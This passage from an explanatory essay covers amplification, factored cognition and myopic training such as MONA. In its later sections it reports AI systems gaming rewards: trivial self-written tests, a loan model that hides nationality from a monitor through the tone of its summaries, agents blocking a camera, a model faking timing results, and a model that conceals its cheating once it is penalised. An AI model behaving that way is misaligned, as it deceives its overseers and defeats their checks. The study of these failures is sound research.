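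Tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words, is also hard to break into parts. An experienced mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail. She can tell a colleague her conclusion, but she can't divide the listening into questions for people who have never heard an engine. A model might learn to recognise the sound from recordings and give a human its verdict, but the human would have to trust that verdict without being able to check it part by part.

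Some tasks lose too much context when people divide them. In the payment program example, the fault lay in a routine that resent orders when the bank was slow. A helper who saw only the payment function could describe every line correctly and never learn about that routine. An engineer who had worked on laser systems gave a real example. The best answer to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem might disappear once somebody understood what the customer really wanted. The ten team members had to explain things to each other constantly to notice such connections. He thought the project would have collapsed if a hundred people had each spent a tenth of the time on it.

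John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considers such losses normal. In an essay he called deliberately one-sided, he argued that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people has seen how badly people divide intellectual work. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would write a much better contract than the two of them together. He also said he had seen product designers do far better when they could write the code themselves than when they had to explain what they wanted to an engineer.

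Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as work on production lines and in competitive markets with interchangeable products. He was also more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he objects that amplification needs nearly everything to divide well, because the human has to split the sub-questions too. A single part that is too hard for one worker and can't be divided further may spoil the answer.

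The usual reply is that companies have conflicts of interest that copies of one helpful person wouldn't. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, pointed out that economists' explanations of why firms and markets are inefficient generally assume that people want different things. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiency in their models goes away.

Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups where about 20 people broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house during the pandemic. Its members trusted each other completely to be honest about their exposure to the virus, yet they often spent hours a week negotiating rules. Most of the negotiating stopped once they agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. They were no more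 honest than before, but each person could now tell from the price how much a risk affected the others, without having to discuss it.

The example suggests that shared goals remove only part of the problem, because people still have to work to find out what others know and need. Dai responded that HCH can do this work because its labour is unlimited. Any system that a developer builds will be finite, so the objection may still apply to it.

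### The theory-practice gap

Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's 2018 co-authors, separates these two issues. He compares the capability of the unaligned benchmark with the most an alignment method could achieve in theory, and then with what developers will actually get from it. He calls the difference between the last two the theory-practice gap.

The best amplification could do in theory is match the ideal amplified human. Shlegeris expects even this ideal to fall short of the benchmark, because there are probably concepts that people can't understand quickly, or at all. A system that has to think in steps people understand can't use such concepts, even though one trained directly for performance can. People who fully believe in factored cognition expect no such shortfall.

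The theory-practice gap adds further problems. Human feedback requires tedious quality control, and the best way to build a powerful system may not fit amplification at all, for example if it involves simulated creatures that compete and evolve. Shlegeris also includes in this gap problems that take an impractical amount of search to answer, such as whether any input would make a system misbehave. Some readers thought that these belong to the theoretical shortfall. His classification makes sense for HCH, since an unlimited tree could try every input, but any tree that a developer could run in practice would have to leave most of them out.

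The distinction matters for deciding what to improve. Suppose the benchmark can do 90 of 100 jobs, an ideal amplified human could do 80, and the trained system does 60. Better data and more training could recover at most 20 of the 30 missing jobs. For the other 10, the developer would need a way to use ideas that people can't break into parts.

A trial with people and no trained model can show how well people divide tasks, while an experiment in which the researchers supply a perfect decomposition mainly shows how much of that decomposition a model retains after training.

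### Puzzles that people had to divide themselves

Ought tried the first of these with problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. Each person worked on a problem for a few minutes, then left notes in a shared document for the next person to continue from. The participants had to work out for themselves how to break the problem into parts.

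Wentworth relayed a participant's account that the exercise went badly. People spent most of their turn catching up with the notes and often repeated work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thinks experience with companies would lead anyone to expect this.

The trial did produce at least one good division. For a problem about prime numbers, the group needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, and someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

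Ought calls the relay iteration, because each worker receives the original problem and the previous worker's partial answer. The tree in HCH uses recursion instead, where a worker sends out small, self-contained questions and waits for the replies. The notes took so long to read partly because everyone had to understand the whole problem, which recursion is supposed to avoid. But somebody would still have to write questions that make sense on their own, and little in the relay suggests that this would have been easy.

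Defenders of the approach add that Ought never expected a small group to solve hard problems without further tools. Its plans relied on much larger trees, in which software would reuse earlier answers and machine learning would do some of the dividing. A success would have been strong evidence for factored cognition, so the failure is some evidence against it, but much weaker evidence than a failure with a large tree would be.

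### Tasks with a ready-made decomposition

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues avoided this difficulty. They wrote the decomposition for each of five puzzles themselves and tested whether a model could learn from it. In one puzzle, the model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to predict where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The program that plays the human splits 40 shuffles into two sets of 20. It asks where the item is after the first 20, then asks where an item in that position would be after 20 more. The model learns short sequences first and uses them to answer questions about longer ones.

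| Puzzle | How the program divides it | Decomposition queries in training |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a shuffle many times | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Evaluate a variable defined through other variables | Find its definition and evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Find the label that belongs to a group of connected points | Ask for a point closer to the label, then ask that point's label | 20,000 |
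| Find the shortest route through a network | Ask for the first stop, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up all values that match a pattern with gaps | Fill one gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |

The models trained with amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, though they needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But they needed only between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per puzzle, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct examples. This difference would matter a great deal if people had to supply the decompositions or the examples.

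Training lost little of the ideal performance on these puzzles, though accuracy fell with depth. The amplified system was always slightly less accurate on longer sequences than the model was on sequences one level shorter, because it needed several correct replies to produce one answer. The program could catch some errors. In the network puzzle, for example, it checked whether the proposed first stop was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it wasn't.

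Christiano and colleagues say that these experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. All five puzzles have short rules that correctly break any case into parts. The experiments also compared amplification with training on correct answers, so they don't show how it would perform against reinforcement learning that rewards results.

In 2021 OpenAI moved closer to real tasks with a system that summarised whole books. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. People could demonstrate or judge each step without reading the book. The decomposition was again fixed in advance, since the program followed the order of the text. People who had read the books gave roughly 5 percent of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, about the score of an average human summary,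 and gave about 15 percent 5 out of 7.

The summaries often read like lists of events, plausibly because of lost context. Someone summarising chapter three can't know that a passing remark will explain the ending. The scores are also out of date. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so developers no longer have to divide a book just to make it fit.

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an experiment in which participants decided for themselves how to divide the questions. They answered exam questions from many academic subjects, and questions about long texts that they had too little time to read properly. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong. With its help, they did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the model alone.

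This result supports the claim that a person working with an unreliable model can outperform either alone, which amplification needs at every round. It is weaker evidence for factored cognition because the participants saw the whole question and could talk to the model freely, so they may have gained mostly from facts it supplied. Exam questions also take minutes rather than months. And beating both a non-expert and a model is easier than matching a specialist, which is the comparison in Wentworth's contract example.

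### When every part has to be right

Even a perfect decomposition fails if the workers make too many mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which has to be right, and a model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps succeed is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The developer can improve this by asking three copies at each step and taking the majority answer. If wrong copies always agree with each other, which is the worst case, the majority is right when at least two copies are right, with probability

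0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997.

If each step succeeds with probability 0.9997, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.9997¹⁰⁰, or about 97 percent. Without the two extra copies per step, the task would usually fail. This calculation leaves out the compute needed for so many model calls.

The calculation assumes that the copies err independently, but they have the same training and usually receive the same wording of the question. If the wording misleads one of them, it will probably mislead all three. Suppose that each copy still errs on 1 percent of steps, but that every copy makes the same mistake on half of these, or 0.5 percent of steps. The chance of getting through 100 steps without such a shared mistake is about 61 percent, and a majority vote cannot do better than this however many copies are added. With three copies, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time.

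A vote also can't correct a bad decomposition. If the human forgets to ask about maintenance costs, three perfect answers about construction won't reveal the omission. Ought worried about failures of this kind, in which each worker acts sensibly on what she can see and nobody notices that the overall process has gone wrong. It suggested that workers could pass the entire tree to colleagues as data to inspect. But the inspectors would also have only 15 minutes each and see only small parts of the tree, so they may not be able to find out why factored cognition failed on the original problem.

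Errors may even spread because they are convincing. Wentworth imagines a helper deep in the tree who ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Most such messages would not be passed on. But if one helper in a thousand wrote one, a tree with a million helpers would produce a thousand of them, and the most persuasive would have the best chance of reaching the top. Asking several people at each level helps little, since a message that convinces one person will often convince the others. Training creates a similar problem when agents learn to please their judge.

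Some tasks tolerate errors better than a chain of 100 necessary steps does. A wrong estimate of train delays would affect a comparison of two transit designs, but it might not change which one ranks higher. The human can also check an answer by asking about the same thing in different ways or having somebody run an experiment. These checks are more useful than another vote because they are less likely to repeat the original mistake.

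### Longer chains and machine-made decompositions

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025 by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, extended these methods to a much larger task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

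A model that got each move right 99 percent of the time would have almost no chance of finishing. Taking the majority answer of three copies would hardly help, since it would still be wrong about 300 times. Nine independent copies per move would give about a 99 percent chance of a perfect run. MAKER used a more efficient vote, which kept asking for answers until one move led by a set margin. It also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that these signaled a confused model and errors that other copies might share.

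The task came fully broken into steps. Each call received the current position and a rule for choosing the next move, so no model had to work out how to solve the puzzle. MAKER shows that a very long chain of steps can stay reliable when each step is small and errors are nearly independent. It has little bearing on Wentworth's doubts, which are about tasks where nobody has such a rule.

In *Recursive Language Models*, published in late 2025 by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab at MIT, the model breaks up the task itself. The input, which may be far too long for the model to read, is stored outside the model as data in a programming environment. The model writes short programs that search this data or cut it into pieces, and can call another model on any piece. This is quite close to Ought's pointers, with a language model in place of the 15-minute worker. The researchers reported good results on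 inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model could normally handle.

Here the model had to decide how to divide each task, so the result is more relevant to factored cognition than MAKER's. However, the tasks were mostly questions about long texts, with known answers that the researchers could use to score the system. Searching a thousand documents for a fact is also easier to divide than designing a product, because most documents are unrelated to each other.

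The most impressive recent case comes from mathematics, where Anthropic has announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof largely autonomously over 11 days in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the main ideas and much of the division into smaller results already existed, but Claude still had to fill in an enormous number of details that all fit together.

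Lean also removes much of the problem of correlated errors. Even if every copy of Claude believed the same false lemma, Lean would reject it, because it checks proofs by the rules of logic and doesn't depend on Claude's training. People can rely on a proof that none of them has read, provided that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly. A transit plan can also be broken into parts, but no program can verify a forecast of how many people will take the train in ten years. The amplified human would have to judge the forecast with helpers that may all have learned the same mistaken assumption about commuters.

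## What is lost by training on judgement instead of results?

A judge who rates actions before anyone has tried them can reward only what she can foresee. Outcome-based training strengthens whatever led to good results, even if nobody could have explained beforehand why it would work. The judge's limited foresight is the main objection to training general-purpose agents on an amplified human's ratings, and it holds even when people can break the task into parts and all the helpers are honest.

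In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano predicted that approval-directed behaviour would, in most situations, capture the benefits of pursuing a goal. Whether he was right depends on how often a good judge would reject the best action.

### Good actions that look bad

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder. They understood only after the game that the move, known as Move 37, was brilliant. A judge rating each move as it was played would have rated it low, and a program trained on her ratings would have learned to avoid it. AlphaGo could find the move because part of its training used only wins and losses.

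The rules of Go determine who won, but measurements of everyday work can be wrong. Suppose an agent has to speed up an online shop's payment page, and a timer in the program measures how long customers wait. The agent considers three actions. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate action | Judge's rating in advance | Score on the timer | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Load the customer's address before she reaches the page | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
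| B: Send the database requests in an odd order | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C: Stop the timer before the bank replies | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Training on the judge's ratings favours A, which is worth 0.6. Training on an accurate measure of the result would favour B, which is worth 0.9, because nobody would have to understand why B's odd order helps. But the shop only has the timer, and training on that favours C, which does nothing for customers. Compared with the best action, training on the judge's ratings loses 0.3 and training on the timer loses the whole 0.9.

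The better method therefore depends on how often the agent finds something like C. If it does so in a fraction p of tasks and finds something like B in the rest, outcome-based training yields 0.9(1 − p) on average. This beats the 0.6 from approval as long as p is below one third. The balance changes if C does damage. With a true worth of −5, outcome-based training comes out ahead only if

0.9(1 − p) − 5p > 0.6,

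which requires p to be below about 5 percent.

Amplification can narrow the gap if the helpers give the judge a reason to rate B above 0.8. For example, one of them might work out that the odd order lets the database reuse data already in memory. If neither the judge nor any copy of the model can see this in advance, asking more copies won't help. She could ask for a trial run, but then she would be judging partly by results.

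### Credit for the early steps

Outcome-based training also handles credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps led to success. For example, an agent can learn from the results of whole sessions that an early search helps it repair the payment program. Training reinforces everything the agent did in a successful session, including steps that made no difference, so the useful steps stand out only over many sessions.

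Suppose an agent succeeds in 70 percent of sessions when it searches the code early and in 40 percent when it doesn't. After 20 sessions of each kind, the difference would typically be about twice its standard error, which is enough for an agent trained on results to start favouring the search. A myopic agent would learn to search only if the judge already thought searching was worthwhile.

Learning from results is slow when the effect is small. If the search raised the success rate only from 48.5 to 51.5 percent, equally strong evidence would take about 2,200 sessions with the search and 2,200 without it. Training doesn't make this comparison explicitly, but it is subject to the same noise. A judge who knew that searching was useful could reward it the first time.

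Where results arrive too late to be useful, as with economic policy, a competing system trained on results also has to rely on someone's predictions. Christiano's example was basic science that will one day improve cancer treatment, since no reinforcement learner can practise on consequences 40 years away. The judge's limited foresight therefore matters least on such tasks, and most where an agent can finish a long job thousands of times and reliably find out whether it worked.

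### Judging with and without hindsight

Christiano suggested that the developer could carry out an action and show the overseer its short-term results before she rates it. Any data that training could use can also be shown to her. In the example, she would see the payment page speed up after B and raise her rating.

She would also see a faster time after C. Christiano's own example was an agent that protects a computer system. If the overseer gives it a high rating whenever she sees no sign of an attack, the agent can earn that rating by stopping attacks or by hiding the signs. When her rating depends on what she observes after the agent acts, the agent has a reason to influence what she observes.

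The obvious remedy is for the overseer to approve only actions whose benefits she can explain in advance, but this would rule out any others. A reader asked Christiano why that would be a problem, since amplification would make the overseer more capable later. He replied that some actions work well in practice for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thought that people's own intelligent behaviour might depend heavily on such actions. By the time amplification had enabled the overseer to explain one, the agent would be capable of others that were even harder to explain.

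Even a judge without hindsight usually reasons partly from experience, and may approve of an action because similar ones have turned out well before. Christiano thought that leaving out this kind of reasoning would make the agent less competitive, while keeping it would bring back some of the dangers of hindsight. For example, if earlier actions only appeared to turn out well because they fooled the attack detector, the judge's experience will lead her to approve of more actions like them.

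His preferred solution was an overseer who knows everything the agent knows, so that she can recognise the hidden benefit and the hidden trick. This is hard because the agent learns through a very large number of small adjustments during training, and nobody knows how to guarantee that the overseer's explicit reasoning captures everything it has learned. Even if she studies the same data, she can miss a pattern that the agent has picked up.

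Rating steps in hindsight also weakens myopic training. If the judge rates every step only after the job ends, an early step that helped mislead her about the final state will get a high rating too. Each step still earns credit only for its own rating, but that rating now depends on later events.

### MONA: foresight from the judge alone

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested what happens when a judge's foresight replaces credit from later steps. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus everything it can expect to earn afterwards. A MONA agent in situation s chooses

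a* = argmaxₐ [rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)].

The first term, rᴵ, is the immediate reward, such as a point for finishing. The second, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She must not base it on what the action leads to. The action also gets no credit for rewards earned at later steps.

In *MONA*, a blog post that shares the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight that comes through the reward from foresight that comes through optimisation. Both can produce an agent that prepares for the future, but a person wrote the first kind into the reward and can therefore predict what the agent will prepare for. Reinforcement learning gets most of its power from the second kind, which MONA gives up.

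MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. For example, an early step might disable a check so that a later one can exploit the gap. Under MONA, the early step earns only its own reward and approval. This is enough to prevent the hack if the overseer sees no particular reason to prefer that first step, even if she doesn't recognise the plan.

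Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same feedback for both. The methods differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted towards earlier actions.

#### Writing the tests and then the code

In the first environment, a language model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote code to pass them. The model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, told to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training. Another copy of Gemini rated the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The code earned up to one point for the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test rating counted a tenth as much as the code score.

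Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the model for writing tests that would be easy to pass later. After about 500 training steps, it would repeat one trivial test ten times. When asked for a sorted list, it tested with a list already in order, then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model sorted the list. Ordinary training achieved higher measured reward across ten runs, but MONA did better on separate tests that neither model had written.

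In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers, why the MONA model didn't also write trivial tests, since these were correct. Lindner answered that nothing in its training pushed it towards them, and that the rater probably had a slight preference for thorough tests despite its instructions. The researchers hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner defended the rater as a fair stand-in for a person who can't fully evaluate the tests but finds ten identical ones odd. Both methods used the same rater, so its preference can't explain why only ordinary training led to trivial tests. But the result suggests that MONA needs a judge with at least a mild preference for honest work.

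MONA does not protect against cheating within a single step. Some models wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and the length penalty limited this. Lindner expects such tricks to be easier to detect because one step leaves less room for them.

#### Loans and a hidden code

The second environment gives the clearest numbers. A model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct label: Welsh applicants should be accepted and English ones rejected. Cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was

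0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The model given ordinary training scored close to the maximum of 1, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English, then used that tone to make its decision. When the researchers switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the switch made no difference to its decisions.

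The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, so for them 0.4 was a success. But MONA would also block a useful pattern that nobody had noticed, and the same results show how much accuracy can be lost that way. Suppose the hidden signal had been legitimate, such as a pattern in an applicant's spending that predicts repayment but that no loan officer can describe. With ordinary training, the model would have learned to pass the signal on in its summary and made nearly every decision correctly. With MONA, it would have stayed at 70 percent, because nothing would have rewarded it for writing a summary that improved the later decision.

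#### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both into the hole and earn two points.

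Here the researchers varied how far ahead the agent optimised and how accurate the approval was. They derived the approval from a policy that did the job as intended, then added random noise to imitate a less perceptive overseer. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera.

With noisier approval, the fully myopic agent failed at the task more often, and agents needed a longer horizon to do it well. At every noise level in the main comparison, some intermediate horizon still gave strong performance without reward hacking. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer horizon to do even the simple task. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, the researchers could lengthen the horizon further before the agent learned to block it. They concede that in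 practice nobody will know how many steps a hack takes, so a developer would have to guess cautiously.

In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored such deals, sometimes signalling their limits through the size of their opening bids, but never settled on one. Both methods ended in competitive bidding, so the environment provided no useful contrast between them. Long-horizon training therefore doesn't always find the profitable strategy, whether that strategy is a hack or a good idea.

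### How far foresight can take an agent

Two theorems in the paper make the limit on performance more precise. If the approval for each action equals the value of continuing perfectly after it, the MONA agent behaves perfectly. A judge who could supply such approval would already know how good every position is, so the result mainly shows that myopia alone doesn't make an agent weak.

The other theorem assumes, more realistically, that the judge knows how well an expert would do if he took over after each possible action. An agent that picks the best action by this standard will do at least as well as the expert, and often better. For instance, if the expert's usual choice leads to a total of 5 and another action, followed by the expert's normal play, leads to 6, the agent takes the other action, while a perfect imitator of the expert would still get 5.

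This supports the case for ratings over imitation, but it also helps explain why Move 37 would be out of reach. A move may be brilliant only for a player strong enough to follow it up. If a human expert takes over afterwards, it may be worth less than the ordinary move. Amplification could raise this limit by having each new judge estimate how well the latest model, rather than the expert, would continue. In the ideal case, repeating this would lead to the best possible play. But the judge's estimates would have to be right about an agent whose abilities she had never observed, and she would lack the comparison with results that would normally correct them.

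Farquhar and colleagues tried adding such a comparison to the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used its score as the summary's approval. The summaries immediately included nationality again, in a form that the frozen model responded to. Although the agent could no longer cooperate with its future self, it could steer the frozen model instead.

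The researchers rank forms of approval by how much they depend on real outcomes. In the safest form, the overseer approves an action only if it fits a plan that she could complete herself. This rules out many good plans that people can recognise but couldn't carry out. She can instead estimate how useful the action would be to a capable agent, as in the main experiments, or ask a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. A form that depends more on outcomes lets the action play out in a simulation. In the form that depends on them most, she waits for the real outcome and passes it back, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

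An amplified judge belongs with the stronger predictors. She can approve of more strategies than an unaided person can, but she may not understand why her helpers expect an action to succeed. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden code and forecast a high score. The judge would then reward the code without knowing it existed.

A strict judge might hold an agent back. A commenter on the blog post suggests that raters should penalise a leap they can't follow, even a correct one, and prefer many small steps that reach the same conclusion. This would make a mathematician's agent write longer proofs, and it could stop an agent with a hunch about a database from ever trying the idea.

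The optimisation horizon gives developers some choice between these extremes. They can train an agent on the results of its next few steps and rely on approval for everything after them. For agents that use a computer, Shah, the paper's senior author, also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action and treating perhaps a hundred clicks as one action. He expected such an agent to be useful, if sometimes inefficient, and took no position on how it would compare with one trained on results. When somebody asked why companies weren't already building agents this way if it worked so well, he declined to speculate, though he doubted that their choices were anywhere near optimal.

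### A learned overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a known correct policy, which no real overseer has. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval that a program had to learn. He first confirmed the original contrast from data that the DeepMind researchers had released. With a standard neural-network training method, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes and did the job as intended in 7.7 percent. Agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never blocked the camera and did the job as intended in 99.9 percent. These percentages come from the released data, so they aren't an independent replication, though Heath also re-ran the simpler tabular version.

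For the extension, he trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it did the intended job only 11.9 percent of the time.

| Training signal in Camera Dropbox | Hacked | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
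| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best pilot run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The drop is hard to attribute to imperfect judgement alone, because Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million. He also ran most settings only once and used very simple classifiers. More training might have closed the gap or brought back the hacking, since, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The pilot makes it plausible that most of the difficulty lies in building a good judge, but it doesn't measure how much performance would be lost by training with a good learned judge.

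### Supervising steps and supervising results

MONA has a lot in common with process supervision, in which a developer rewards the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. Shah explained that whether feedback applies to steps or results is a separate choice from whether credit flows back from later steps. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments received feedback on every step and still learned to hack, because they also received credit from later steps.

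Early comparisons of the two kinds of feedback used mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on school-level word problems. Rewarding the final answer produced about as many correct answers as rewarding the reasoning steps, and needed less labelling. But models trained only on final answers more often reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. With feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated it, the share of correct answers with a reasoning error fell from 14 to 3.4 percent.

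In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for judging individual steps, using harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels of steps and trained a model to pick the best of many candidate solutions. It picked a correct one for 78 percent of the problems, against 72 percent for a model trained on final answers. However, they tested only the choice among finished solutions, and didn't use the labels to train the model that wrote them by reinforcement learning.

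In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, almost entirely by rewarding correct final answers and correct formatting. Its success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to over 70 percent. It learned to check its work and try other approaches, although no judge had rewarded either habit.

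DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps, and gave three reasons for stopping. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is hard to judge, because automatic labels were poor and human labels were too expensive to scale. And a learned model that judges steps invites reward hacking, so the developer has to keep retraining it. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers, but thought the benefit didn't justify the extra computation in large-scale training. In the same month, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, reported strong results for its Kimi k1.5 model, which was also trained without step-level rewards.

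This is strong evidence that training on results works better than training on step-by-step judgement when a program can check the answer. It is weaker evidence against MONA, which counts everything up to the next reward or response from the environment as one step. When a model solves a mathematics problem in one go, all its reasoning is one step. A myopic agent could learn to reason in the same way before each action, and the judge would rate only the action it chose. MONA does not pass credit from later actions back to earlier ones, so its disadvantage should show mainly in tasks such as a long software repair, where the agent acts, sees what happens and acts again.

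DeepSeek itself returned to judgement for a task without checkable answers. For DeepSeekMath-V2, in November 2025, it trained one model to grade complete proofs and another to write proofs that earned high grades. The company argued that a correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and that many theorems have no final answer to compare. As the writer improved, DeepSeek spent more computation on grading to keep the grader ahead, which is close to the idea behind amplification. The system reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The grader judged whole proofs instead of steps, but it didn't have to wait for any consequences, because a proof can be checked from its text alone, while a change to a payment system can't.

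### When the measured result is wrong

The case for outcome-based training depends on the measured result being close to the one people want. Early in 2025 Shah wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking, and he and his colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time. Developers could monitor their agents and fix the reward when they noticed a problem.

In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with the timing code so that the program only appeared fast, much like action C. A year later, gaming also made it hard to measure how capable a new model was. METR gave three different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had exploited the task, and didn't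 consider the estimates robust.

Because of this gaming, the unaligned benchmark that amplification is compared with may be weaker than it scores. An employer gains nothing when an agent passes a test by changing the test. But gaming would have to be common to cancel the advantage of learning from results. In the example with A, B and C, it would have to affect a third of all tasks if wasted work were the only harm. Developers also repair the measures that agents exploit, and each repair makes outcome-based training more competitive.

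Repairs become less reliable when developers train against the monitor that finds the problems. OpenAI showed this in 2025 with a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to. When the company heavily penalised such reasoning, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The loan model had likewise learned to satisfy its monitor while still using nationality. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. They think MONA might already be worth its drawbacks where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable.

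A developer can measure what is lost if she has an accurate test that is too slow or expensive to use throughout training. She could train one agent on judgement and another on results, then use the test to compare them on the same held-out tasks. In the payment example, she might time a few hundred real purchases by hand. An agent that had learned B would then score higher than one that had learned A, and C would no longer earn anything. MONA nearly always produces a lower training score, but that doesn't measure what is lost, because ordinary reinforcement learning optimises that score directly and MONA doesn't.

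## What happens when the agent learns to please the judge?

A judge with limited foresight rejects some good actions. If the agent can also fool her, she approves some bad ones, and training on her ratings makes those bad actions more common. This is approval gaming: the agent earns high ratings for output that looks good to the judge but isn't. Much of the worry is about safety, because an agent that has learned to deceive its overseer may hide something worse than sloppy work. But approval gaming also makes the agent less useful. A shop that pays for a repair and gets only a convincing report that it was done has wasted its money, even if nothing dangerous happened.

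### When convincing ideas beat good ones

Training on ratings searches among outputs that no human would have written, which gives approval its advantage over imitation but also creates the risk of gaming. Hubinger notes that this search can find convincing bad ideas as well as good ones. An agent trained by imitation misses most of the good ideas along with most of the bad ones.

Which effect is larger depends on how hard the training searches as well as on how good the judge is. Suppose the judge rates 999 of every 1,000 possible outputs correctly, and the remaining one is worthless but gets the highest rating of all. If the agent draws n outputs at random and submits the one she would rate highest, it submits a worthless one with probability

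1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each output has a one-in-a-thousand chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one does is 0.1 percent for a single output, about 10 percent for a hundred independent outputs and 63 percent for a thousand. Reinforcement learning doesn't draw outputs independently, but it too is more likely to find a weakness in the judge as it tries more of them. Once it finds one, it makes the output that exploits it more likely, in similar situations too. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to her accuracy during training.

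Amplification can spread the damage from one round to the next, because the judge's helpers were also trained on ratings. Hubinger also sees a possible benefit, since a model trained for approval might give the judge more useful information than an imitator would, making her a better overseer. But he warns that such a model may become harder to inspect if it has a reason to hide how it wins approval. This would also delay a developer who won't continue until the overseer is confident the model is safe.

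### Flaws that take a long time to appear

An idea can seem compelling but turn out to be useless when somebody tries it. If this happens quickly, the developer will notice that training on approval has produced a weak system. But Hubinger points out that if it takes a very long time to discover which ideas are bad, the method may at first look much more competitive than it is.

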